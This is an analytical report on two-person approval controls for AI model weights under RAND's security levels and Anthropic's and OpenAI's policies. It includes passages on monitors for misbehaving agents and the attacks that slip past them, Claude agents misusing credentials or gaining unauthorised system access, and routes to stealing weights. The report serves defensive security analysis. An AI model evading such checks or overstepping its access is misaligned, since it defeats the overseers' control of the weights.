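Unlike the SL3 quota, this limit also covers answers sent to customers. If a token of text takes about four bytes, 50 gigabytes a year is roughly 400 tokens per second. Four customers could use that up at 100 tokens per second each, a rate RAND mentions as a possible limit for one account, so it is easy to see why its experts complained about harm to legitimate use. A developer could set up more protected areas, each with its own copy of the weights and its own allowance, but a thief with access to several could then take a different portion of the weights from each.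 RAND says more research is needed to find the right threshold.

People with direct access to the weights would also come under a programme comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the Defense Department uses to check people who work with nuclear weapons. The security team would grow to about 100 people. Experts disagreed deeply about whether all this is worth the trouble. Some believed that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the strongest states. The most controversial measures were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

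### What may leave the room at SL5

At SL5, all copies of the weights are either in a completely isolated network or inside special hardware. RAND requires several people to strictly review and approve any removal of information from the isolated network, including paper documents, and expects such removals to be rare.

The data travels in encrypted form on something easy to destroy, such as an optical disc, that holds at most a hundredth of the full weights, or 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network in a month across all forms of communication. Fifty researchers with SL3 quotas could together remove the same amount, so taking the useful part of the model would again take two months. But while the researchers at SL3 could use their quotas without asking each time, thieves at SL5 would have to get at least ten separate discs past several reviewers.

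The weights may leave the network only inside a device modelled on a hardware security module, a sealed unit that companies use to work with secret keys without revealing them. The monthly limit does not cover such transfers. The SL3 rule on copying still applies at SL5, so several people, including an executive, would presumably have to approve them.

At SL5, anyone who interacts with the system, whatever their rank, must have another trusted and authorised person present. This rule is the closest to two-person control of a bank vault, because the second person can watch the work. It also takes up two people's time for every task.

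RAND also rules out emergency exceptions. If someone loses the password or security key that protects the weights, the data is gone for good, and staff cannot appeal to anyone for another way in. Nor may they break the security rules to repair a failed production system, so the start-up that needed access at three in the morning would have to wait for a second authorised person. Few companies would accept that willingly. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Work on SL5 has continued, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) used RAND's term for their own standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

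RAND prefers the special hardware to the isolated network for models in everyday use. The device would hold the weights, run the model and allow some limited fine-tuning, but it would have no function for releasing the weights. Even a large group of conspirators, or the chief executive, could not get them out. RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals. It also makes human approval much less important, because the device could not release the weights even if people approved it.

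RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It left some questions open, including whether one device should be able to pass the weights to another so that a company could add capacity quickly. If it can, the company again has to decide how many people must approve the transfer.

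## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the approval system it built, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024, five months after RAND's report, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the requirement for multi-party controls. The first version had included them in a list of security measures for ASL-3 models. The new version replaced that list with a required outcome, that Anthropic be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was running a system in which a second person approves access to the weights, although its policy no longer required one.

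### The October 2024 rewrite

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the protections such a model required. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy, the term has meant only the protections, which are a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft. A model needs both once it passes a capability threshold, or once Anthropic can no longer show that it is well below one.

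Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company announced its approval system, sets two capability thresholds for the ASL-3 Security Standard. One is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

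To claim that it meets the Security Standard, the company has to satisfy four criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic has to do |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Work out which attackers could reach which assets and how, for example with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques |
| Security frameworks | Follow industry standards on access, software supply, monitoring and staffing, and extend them where needed |
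| Audits | Develop plans to audit the design and running of the security programme, and to share the findings with management |
| Third-party environments | Document how models on a partner's machines meet the other criteria |

None of the four requires a second person to approve anything. The closest wording is under security frameworks, where Anthropic expects to include "access management, and weight access minimization and monitoring". A company could satisfy that by cutting its authorised staff from 200 to 20 and letting each of the 20 open the weights alone. The guidance Anthropic agreed to follow, but only "where appropriate", includes RAND's report, which has rules on several approvers.

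On the same day, Anthropic published a separate list of its security plans for ASL-3, which it called "non-binding". The list included multi-party authorization, in more detail than the commitment Anthropic had just removed. To get access, an employee would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. Access would be temporary and limited to the permissions the job needed. Anthropic also planned research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and decoys, including fake model weights, to expose an intruder who opened them. It wrote that many of the listed measures were already in place but didn't specify which.

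### Why a company might prefer results to lists

Anthropic said it wanted to adapt its safeguards more flexibly as its understanding of the risks improved. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) attributed this to a review of the company's first year under the policy. But the lapses it described concerned tests of what the models could do. For instance, Anthropic had finished one set of tests three days late and had used different test tasks from the placeholders in the policy. These lapses give little indication of whether a rule on multi-party controls had hindered anyone. In February 2026 Anthropic called its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid", but gave no example.

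There are better arguments for the change. When a policy names a specific control, a company can appoint an approver who says yes to everything and get the same credit as a company whose approvers read each request. A fixed list can also hinder a move to better controls. A developer that built RAND's sealed device for the weights would have little use for human approval, but a policy that named human approval would still require it. The 2023 wording was also so loose that Anthropic gave up less than it might seem.

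The new policy also defines the attackers more exactly than the old one, which referred broadly to non-state attackers and states. It covers activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Someone hired to test the defences can use this list to decide whose methods to imitate. Anthropic later narrowed the part about employees, which led to a dispute.

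### What outsiders lost

Suppose a developer quietly lets 200 researchers open its most dangerous model's weights without a second person's approval. Under a policy like Anthropic's first one, an employee who noticed could report a specific breach and cite a log entry with no second approver. Under the new kind of policy, the employee has to argue that the company is no longer highly protected against most attackers. Managers can reply that monitoring and network limits make up for the missing approver, and the employee will rarely have the information to prove them wrong. If the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer.

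These two people also decide whether the company meets the standard. Staff first make the case that it does in a Safeguards Report. The two executives then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company goes ahead. The approval must be repeated at least once a year. When the rewrite took effect, Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder of the company, as the officer.

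*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an early reaction to the new policy, accepts that exact safeguards are hard to settle in advance. But it argues that this makes the procedure for checking them "super important", and that the procedure consists of little more than the two executives deciding. It suggests strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious approach. The criticism began with the safeguards against misuse, but it applies equally to security, where the same two people decide.

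The rewrite does provide for a third-party review about once a year, but Anthropic limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and the Security Standard is now defined by an outcome. A reviewer could confirm that staff wrote a Safeguards Report and that both executives approved it without checking whether a thief could get the weights. The public wouldn't learn this from the audit criterion either, because it requires plans to audit and has the findings go to management.

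Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the company has achieved the outcome. The standard puts no number on "most attackers", and the absence of a known theft is weak evidence, since the owner may not notice one. Only the few specific parts of the standard are easy to check. For example, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security and related work, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2 per cent, just inside the range.

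The argument from flexibility justifies letting a company replace one control with another, but not without telling anyone. Anthropic could have kept two-party control as the policy's default and promised to announce and explain any substitute in the changelog it already publishes. That would have preserved most of the flexibility and suited the purpose Anthropic later described for the RSP, which was to act as an "internal forcing function" on the company. However, Anthropic went on to build the control without a binding promise to do so, which suggests that this particular company did not need one.

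### The system announced in May 2025

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections as a precaution when it released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to dangerous weapons, so Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed the protections, though it had not concluded that they were necessary. It kept the option of turning them off if the model proved to be below the threshold.

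The approval system was one of more than 100 new controls. The elements Anthropic reported (security key, justification, a second party's approval at the time of the request, automatic expiry) match the non-binding plans of October 2024 almost exactly. Anthropic also wrote that the system "automates" the requirement, which implies that software holds each request until someone approves it, rather than relying on people to remember the rule.

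The system's start date is unclear. In July 2023 Anthropic was "implementing" two-party controls. The May 2025 report lists the system among the improvements made for ASL-3, but later refers to the "continued use of two-party control". Anthropic most likely had an earlier version and automated or extended it for ASL-3.

Anthropic's announcement included two-party authorization among the best practices that other security-conscious organisations had already established. The report's reasons for the control include lighter monitoring, lower risk from any one compromised account, and a colleague's review of each request before anyone gets powerful access.

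If a criminal group gets a malicious program onto an engineer's laptop, the program may not run, because Anthropic allows only approved software on its machines. Anthropic credits this measure with blocking less sophisticated malware. If the program does run, the group can type and click as the engineer, but it cannot touch her security key, so it has to trick her into touching it. It must then persuade her colleague to approve a false request. Even then, the group gets only a session that soon expires, on a network that restricts how much data can leave.

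### Approval and the limit on outgoing data

Anthropic called its "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of outgoing data, the more unusual and experimental part of its security. Because model weights are so large, limiting bandwidth makes them slow to steal. Anthropic aims to set the limit so low that even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would struggle to get the weights out before being detected.

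This defence works if S / R is greater than D, where S is the size of the weights, R is the highest rate at which data can leave, and D is the time the company needs to notice and stop a theft. For the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, a company that needs two weeks to notice and stop a theft must keep the rate below about 13 megabits per second. If it needs a year, roughly how long Ding's uploads to his own account went on, the rate must stay below about half a megabit per second. If a tenth of the weights is enough for the thief, as RAND recommends assuming, both limits must be ten times lower.

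The output limit makes S / R larger, while two-party control can make D smaller by leaving the security team fewer sessions to check. Anthropic wrote that the two controls together make it "more manageable" to monitor access to the weights. Each control also partly makes up for gaps in the other. The output limit slows a thief who has bypassed the approval step, and the approval step protects a model so small that an output limit would barely delay its theft.

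In May 2025 the limit was not yet strong enough to do this alone. Anthropic described it as preliminary, published no rate, and expected it to make theft very difficult only "over time". Until then the company had to rely more on the approval step and the monitoring. Setting up the limits had already been useful, though, because it forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems. The company also saw the limits as preparation for moving the weights to networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

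### Code review, with help from Claude

Both controls depend on the code behind them, so the extra code reviews mentioned earlier matter as much as the approval step. Anthropic requires these reviews only on "some changes", but it also gives particular teams ownership of the critical parts of the code.

To avoid slowing its engineers down, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, "especially for less sensitive files". For example, Claude helps review small updates to already approved pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that colleagues review before they join the shared code. Authors often make a few corrections after approval, and a person would otherwise have to review each one.

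An engineer could hide a significant change in a late correction. For example, after getting approval for a 300-line change, they could submit an update that fixes a spelling mistake and also lengthens the access period from four hours to 400. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear how well the system protects against this. Claude strengthens the review if it only points a human reviewer to the lines that matter, but if its approval can replace a person's, the system falls short of RAND's rule for SL3, which requires at least two people and no way to bypass them.

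In February 2026, Anthropic published some evidence of how well people and models do such work. Claude Code, a tool with which Claude writes and runs programs for an engineer, usually shows its user a command before running it, unless the user has allowed that kind of command in advance. Anthropic found that this human check seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all commands are harmless and users stop being careful. Most users had also set code changes and simple commands to go through automatically. Anthropic separately tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5, which caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated sessions containing subtle attacks.

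Anthropic called the test an early pilot, and the monitor was looking for misbehaving AI agents rather than dishonest engineers. Still, the results suggest that Claude is useful as an additional reviewer but would be risky to rely on alone, since about one attack in eleven got past it.

Colleagues who approve access to the weights may become careless in the same way as the human users, because they also see almost nothing but honest requests. But requests for the weights are presumably rarer than commands from a coding tool and look more serious, so approvers may well pay closer attention. It would help to know how often they refuse or question a request, but Anthropic did not include that figure in its 2025 report.

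### Who approves, and for how long

The May 2025 report calls the approver only "a second party". In February 2026, Anthropic specified "a second employee" in a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. That could still mean anyone on the payroll, a member of the same team or someone from a short list. The approver could also report to the person asking, which may make it awkward to refuse. Anthropic's mention of "peer review" suggests a coworker, as in its 2023 definition, rather than the security staff whom RAND wants to review sensitive actions at SL3.

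Anthropic also did not disclose how long a permission lasts, saying only that the period is "limited". The table below shows that the length makes a large difference. It uses the earlier example of a hypothetical developer that approves 40 requests a week, and assumes that each permission goes to someone who does not already have access.

| Length of each permission | Account-hours per week | Accounts with access at any moment |
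|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | Fewer than 1 |
| 4 hours | 160 | About 1 |
| 7 days | 6,720 | 40 |
| 30 days | 28,800 | About 171 |
| No expiry (200 people with standing access) | 33,600 | 200 |

A 30-day permission would fit Anthropic's description, because it is limited and times out automatically, but it would remove only about a seventh of the exposure. Anthropic probably grants much shorter periods, because its stated aim was to reduce what the security team has to monitor. In February 2026 it reported that privileged accounts on its cloud systems must log in again every hour. This restricts a thief who has stolen a logged-in session, but it doesn't shorten the permission, because the rightful user can log in again.

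### Machines, agents and other models

The rule applies to "any employee needing access to model weights". It does not cover the automated accounts that load the weights to answer customers, which are one of the possible bypasses mentioned earlier. Anthropic did not explain in the 2025 report what protects these accounts from its own staff.

AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, are harder to classify. An agent working on an engineer's machine may be able to use her permissions. If a colleague has approved her for a four-hour session with the weights, the colleague has judged her reason and her character, but has perhaps not considered what the agent might do in that time. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, its staff were increasingly using coding agents autonomously, some of them outside sandboxes (sealed environments that restrict what a program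 can reach). Claude Opus 4.6 had also, very rarely, used login credentials in ways its user did not intend, or tried to force changes into the main copy of the shared code. Anthropic did not link any of these cases to model weights, but they show that an agent may use an engineer's permissions for something she never asked for, which an approval system that checks only the engineer would not detect.

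The report also leaves unclear which models the rule covers. Read literally, "model weights" means the weights of every Claude model. But Anthropic announced the system as part of ASL-3, and some of its models, such as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, do not need that level of protection. The older ASL-2 Security Standard does not require a second approver.

Anthropic also offers its models through cloud providers, which it requires to have "equivalent security controls". Its examples of these controls include code review by several people and "access approval controls for model deployments", but not a second person's approval each time a provider's employee wants to access the weights. Outsiders later disputed whether the providers are covered in practice.

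### Exceptions and redactions

At the end of the security chapter, Anthropic lists work it still had to do. The first item is "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", and the next is better tracking of whether staff resolve exceptions on time. Some of the controls therefore had gaps on the day the company declared the standard met. But Anthropic was writing about all of its more than 100 controls, so this does not prove that anyone could reach the weights without a second approver.

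The admission is to Anthropic's credit, and a company of its size that claimed to have no exceptions would be hard to believe. But the admission is of limited use because Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions each control had. A single exception to two-party control could matter more than dozens of exceptions to the rules on office laptops, as with the emergency accounts in the earlier example.

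An open bypass is also more serious under a list of fixed requirements than under a standard that relies on overall judgment. RAND's SL3 list forbids any way around the review of sensitive code, so a developer following it would fail that requirement until it closed the gap. Under Anthropic's standard, the two executives can weigh the gap against everything else and still conclude that the weights are highly protected against most attackers.

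Anthropic has security reasons for withholding some of this. A list of approvers would show a foreign intelligence service whom to recruit, and a description of an open bypass would show an attacker how to use it. Disclosing how long permissions typically last, or how many exceptions were closed in a year, would help an attacker much less.

The company's later reports added little detail. Its Opus 4.6 sabotage report, published in February 2026, listed ten notable controls for protecting weights. Two-party control was the only one with a footnote saying that Anthropic had removed text for reasons of public safety. The remaining description extended the rule to "other sensitive resources", without naming them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) confirms that Anthropic gave the full text to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR could therefore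 read the missing passage, but access to the text did not by itself let it test the control.

In July 2026 Anthropic changed its policy so that public versions of its risk reports must indicate where it has removed material. It published the next report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, notes that the report lists the same ten controls and that Anthropic redacted caveats on six. The company did not identify the six, so the public cannot tell whether approval by a second employee is among them.

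## The dispute over whom Anthropic's standard covers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers Anthropic must stop, and a footnote specifies which employees. Anthropic rewrote that footnote on 14 May 2025, the same month it announced its approval system, and the new wording excludes anyone who can request access to the weights. In November 2025, a critic outside the company argued that Anthropic was probably failing to meet its standard because people at its cloud providers might be able to take the weights. The two sides then found that they disagreed about what "insider" meant.

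### One footnote, two wordings

From October 2024, Anthropic promised controls that would "mitigate most insider risk". Its only exception was for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which presumably means very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. Anthropic kept this wording in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025.

In version 2.2, Anthropic promises to mitigate only "basic insider risk" and excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The old wording excluded only employees who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Either condition is now enough, and an employee no longer has to be "highly" sophisticated to be excluded.

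Anthropic also defines "sophisticated" by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or "can request time-limited access" to them. A basic insider has neither kind of access. A junior engineer who can request a four-hour session is therefore a sophisticated insider, even if a basic insider in the sales department is a better hacker.

The two definitions overlap. The engineer in the earlier example has no access until a colleague approves her request, so on most days she is a basic insider. But she can file a request at any time, so she also meets the definition of a sophisticated insider. Anthropic presumably wants people who meet both definitions to count as sophisticated, because otherwise its exclusion would cover hardly anyone in a company where all access is temporary.

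The phrase "can request" is less clear. If every employee may file a request for a colleague to judge, the standard does not cover the risk from anyone in the workforce. If the software accepts requests only from a fixed list of people, the standard leaves out only the risk from those people. The footnote does not give the number of people who can make requests.

| Attacker | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
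|---|---|---|
| Employee who cannot get access to systems that process weights, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| Employee who can request access, acting alone or for a rival company | In scope | Out of scope |
| Employee whom a foreign state has recruited | Largely out of scope | Out of scope |
| Criminals who take over an employee's account | In scope | In scope |

The row on foreign states changes little because the main text of both versions already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Both versions gave "insider compromise" as an example of those programmes' methods. The main change is in the row above it. An engineer who worked with the weights and wanted to start a rival company, as Ding did, was in scope in April 2025 and out of scope by June. RAND counts such people among the insiders that a system at SL3 should probably stop.

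On its policy page, Anthropic calls this "a minor revision, amending a footnote". Only a footnote changed, but the change removed the people with the easiest access to the weights from the standard's scope.

### A control that exceeds the standard

Anthropic built two-party control for employees who need temporary access to the weights, and version 2.2 excludes the risk from those same employees. The approval system therefore provides more protection against a dishonest engineer than the standard requires. Anthropic could make the permissions last longer, or let people approve requests without reading them, and still keep its promise about insiders.

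The definition also does not distinguish between standing access and access under two-party control. Suppose the hypothetical developer moves its 200 people from standing access to short, approved sessions. Exposure would fall steeply, but all 200 would still count as sophisticated insiders because they could request access. Neither making this change nor reversing it would affect the developer's compliance with the insider part of the standard.

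Anthropic still has reason to keep the second approver, because the standard covers criminal groups and corporate spies, who often get in by taking over the account of someone with access. An attacker who does this is not an insider, so Anthropic has to be highly protected against them, and the second approver is one of the obstacles they face. One outside reader doubted that a company could stop organised crime without also meeting the older, stricter promise about insiders, because hacking an insider and using their access is so common.

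If Anthropic removed the approver, its executives would therefore need to explain what else stops the hijacker. They might point to the engineer's physical security key, which the hijacker also needs, but the key doesn't stop the engineer herself. The measures Anthropic could most easily weaken without breaching its standard are those that work only against a willing insider, such as choosing approvers who understand the task or looking for pairs of colleagues who always approve each other.

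Anthropic also said it was committed to "further enhancing these protections" in preparation for higher security levels. It gave no date or measure, so the statement shows what the company intends more than it limits what the company may change.

### Anthropic's reasons

The policy's changelog shows the exclusion was deliberate. Anthropic argued that the dangers the ASL-3 standard addresses "do not warrant protection" against either group of insiders, and gave a reason for each of the two capabilities that trigger the standard.

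Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to get help with weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, than through theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal a model would not change the risk much.

A later incident gives this some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which they could reach for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April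 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, and the contractors did not need them to use the unfiltered model.

But having few potential thieves only makes theft less likely. It doesn't limit how many people could use the weights after a single theft. If one employee posted them online, everyone would have access to an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. The company also couldn't recall the published file, whereas it can repair a jailbreak, or close a contractor's account in 90 minutes.

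Anthropic's other reason concerned models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher. It wrote that the danger at this level of capability generally comes from AI systems that sabotage the company from within, and does not depend on anyone stealing weights. This fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, meant to prevent weight theft, at exactly that level.

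A less flattering possibility, given the timing, is that Anthropic could not meet the old wording in time for its new model. No public evidence supports this, and the company was about to announce the control that would have been its best argument that it met the old wording. In the same announcement, however, it admitted that some of its controls still had exceptions and bypasses. Anthropic could have resolved the question by stating whether it believed it met the old wording on 13 May.

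### The case about the cloud providers

Customers can use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership that added Microsoft's. The weights are therefore on machines in these companies' data centres. On the day of the Microsoft announcement, the outside critic published an argument he had sent to Anthropic a month or two earlier.

He first cites the standard's list of attackers, which includes "corporate espionage teams" and makes no exception for teams at companies that host Claude. All three hosts build or sell AI models of their own, which gives them a motive to steal Claude's weights.

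Because Claude is available in many regions, he then inferred that its weights are in many ordinary data centres rather than a few specially guarded ones. A senior executive who wanted the weights could order a team to visit the machines, alter the entry records or redirect a copy to a different machine. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof entry records at every site.

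The last step is technical. A machine has to hold the weights in memory while it answers questions, and someone with unlimited time alone with the hardware can read that memory in many known ways. Anthropic had published a paper on what a data centre would need to prevent this. Most of the measures it described were not yet standard practice, and the critic took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not have them all.

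He also considered the standard's exclusion of about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop novel attacks. He did not think it applied, because a company needs no novel attack to open a machine it owns. He also argued that if Amazon and Google are on the list, many other companies of similar ability belong there too, making the total much larger than ten.

He claimed only that Anthropic was "probably" in breach, and he did not call its choice reckless. He estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year. He was interested in whether the written policy constrained Anthropic at all.

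Two-party control at Anthropic is almost irrelevant to this route, because the approver sees requests from Anthropic's employees, not from technicians in another company's data centre. Anthropic's May 2025 report required cloud providers to have equivalent controls, including approval of access for model deployments. Those controls should help against one dishonest technician, but they help much less in the critic's scenario, where an executive has authority over both the person who requests access and the person who approves it.

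### Replies from Anthropic's side

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied publicly that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment in which it deploys models, "and cloud environments are no different". He said it had made no exceptions for the cloud providers, but he would not discuss particular partners. According to the critic, Clinton later wrote in a short message that the May 2025 change to the footnote dealt with the concern.

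These are different defences. The footnote is unnecessary if the protections hold in the data centres, but if it applies, Anthropic can comply even where the protections would fail.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued at first that the scenario was out of scope. He read "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, wherever that person works, and pointed to guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support him. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams assigned, with an executive's approval, to steal from partners. His main concern at this level of capability was terrorists, alone or in small groups.

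The critic replied that no one he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading counted about 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, while he and others had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and expected people inside Anthropic to outnumber those who did.

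They turned out to be counting different people. The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could include anyone with login or physical access to the machine. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He wrote that he had asked around and was still not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

A data-centre employee who can touch the machine but has no permission to open the weights is in scope under his narrower reading. Karnofsky accepted this, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people too. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners. By then the disagreement was mostly about facts. He promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

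The critic has the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees" and dealt with partners' data centres under a separate criterion, so it would be strange if the footnote covered a Google technician. But Anthropic only promises protection against "most attackers" under the standard, so it could fail to protect against three unusually well-placed companies and still argue that it had met the standard as a whole.

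Neither side proved much about the facts. One participant in the debate cited Amazon's Nitro system, hardware designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can log in to a customer's machine. NCC Group, a security company, had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that an executive could simply look at the weights. The critic answered that the design doesn't rule out an attack on the physical hardware by a team with unlimited access. Nitro is also Amazon's own system, so it isn't evidence about Google or Microsoft.

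### What would decide the matter

Anthropic could settle the dispute over wording by stating whether a partner's employees can count as insiders, and whether "access" means permission to open the weights or the ability to reach the machine that holds them.

Anthropic required itself to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria" in a partner's environment, so the most useful source for the facts probably already exists. An independent reviewer who read that document for all three providers could find out whether the weights are encrypted in memory, who holds the keys, and how many of each provider's staff can obtain them. The reviewer would also need to know whether one executive can overrule the provider's approval step.

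Anthropic and a provider could test whether the hardware resists a determined team, which documents would not show, by loading decoy weights onto a normal production machine. They would give hired attackers the access that a cooperative executive could arrange, then see whether the attackers get the decoys out before anyone at Anthropic notices. A successful theft would confirm the critic's fear for that provider. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, since another team might do better, but still much more than either side has offered so far.

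The number of people with access also matters. A provider's controls are close to Anthropic's own if only ten people there can reach unencrypted weights and each needs approval from a colleague in another department. But if several hundred technicians can reach them under one manager's authority, Anthropic's approval system covers only one of the ways to get to the weights.

### Version 3 and the duty to report changes

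On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Four updates followed, up to version 3.4 in July. Anthropic summarised each update on its policy page without mentioning a change to weight security, so the weight security rules in version 3.4 probably date from February.

The main text of version 3.4 does not mention two-party control or a second approver. It has no counterpart to the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders, and it no longer lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic must stop. The critic's argument therefore has little basis in the current policy. Whether Anthropic met its standard between November and February is still unresolved.

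Anthropic has replaced the old criteria with a plan to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". It may change the specific measures as long as they remain at least as robust. Anthropic says this part of the policy is an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the document, so the plan alone provides little assurance.

The firmer rule is in the section on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. When a report describes an existing safeguard, Anthropic must keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is the first under this policy and has an appendix on weight security. Anthropic's sabotage report of that month lists two-party control, and so does its August Risk Report, according to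 the commentary mentioned earlier.

Two-party control is therefore now a practice that Anthropic describes and may drop. If Anthropic drops it, the company must report the change, at least if it considers the change noteworthy. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

Version 3.4 is firmer than version 2.2 on this one control, although version 3 is looser in other respects. The employee in the earlier example, who noticed 200 researchers opening the weights without a second approver, had no specific rule to cite under version 2.2. Under version 3.4, the employee can compare the researchers' conduct with the report's description and ask why nobody reported the difference. Anthropic lets staff send such complaints, anonymously if they wish, to more than one person, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible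 Scaling Officer.

The public may not learn of a change until seven months after it happens. Since July, Anthropic has been allowed to write each report as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report, published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July. If Anthropic had removed the second approver on 16 July, it could have left this out of the August report and disclosed it in the next one, due by mid-February 2027.

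Redactions may hide it for longer, because a reader can't tell whether the missing words describe a stronger system or a long list of exceptions. Employees can see more than outside readers, but fewer of them are now guaranteed the full text. The previous version required Anthropic to share it with all regular-clearance staff, while version 3.4 requires sharing it with at least 200 employees and giving the others a minimally redacted copy.

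Under Anthropic's rules, an outside reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, sees everything Anthropic can legally share, and publishes an opinion on the redactions. Anthropic has to commission a review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that passes its threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, a power the trust gained in April 2026. The reviewer would judge the report and its reasoning but would not test whether the software refuses an unapproved request.

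### Where Anthropic wants insider protection to go

Version 3.4 also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which go far beyond anything Anthropic promised in 2025. Anthropic thinks that once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", including its own chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Version 2.2 had placed these insiders out of scope.

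Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally. They also don't necessarily require a second approver, because they call for "controls and/or monitoring", and a developer could choose monitoring. At the same level, Anthropic expects security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, except that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If such a regime covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic could host Claude with them without having to defend it against their executives.

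Anthropic's own plans lean towards monitoring. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for improving security and other areas, which the policy describes as "not hard commitments". The policy also summarises plans for an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. A complete log could expose two colleagues who approve each other's thefts, which the approval step cannot do, but perhaps only after the weights had been stolen.

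The policy describes the insiders whom this system should watch as "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The concern about AI systems became more concrete in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests. The models in all four incidents were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, and in the first three a misconfigured test environment let them onto the internet. None of these incidents shows that a model can get past two-party control. But an agent that already runs on the machines holding its weights does not have to ask a colleague for access to them, and the 2025 definitions of an insider, which were written with people in mind,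 do not specify how to classify such an agent.

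## What other developers require and say they run, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI described an approval system for model weights in June 2024, eleven months before Anthropic announced its own. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) states that access to OpenAI's research storage that holds weights "requires multi-party approval". The two frameworks OpenAI has published since then mention such approval for weights only as a possibility or an example, so the company has claimed more about its practice than it has promised. The comparison at the end gives no verdict on Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or xAI.

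### An approval service for the research clusters

OpenAI built its research systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and manages access to them with AccessManager, an internal service it wrote. When an employee requests access to a resource, AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in OpenAI's policy for that resource. The policies vary in strictness, and for storage that contains weights, several parties must approve and access expires after a set period unless someone renews it.

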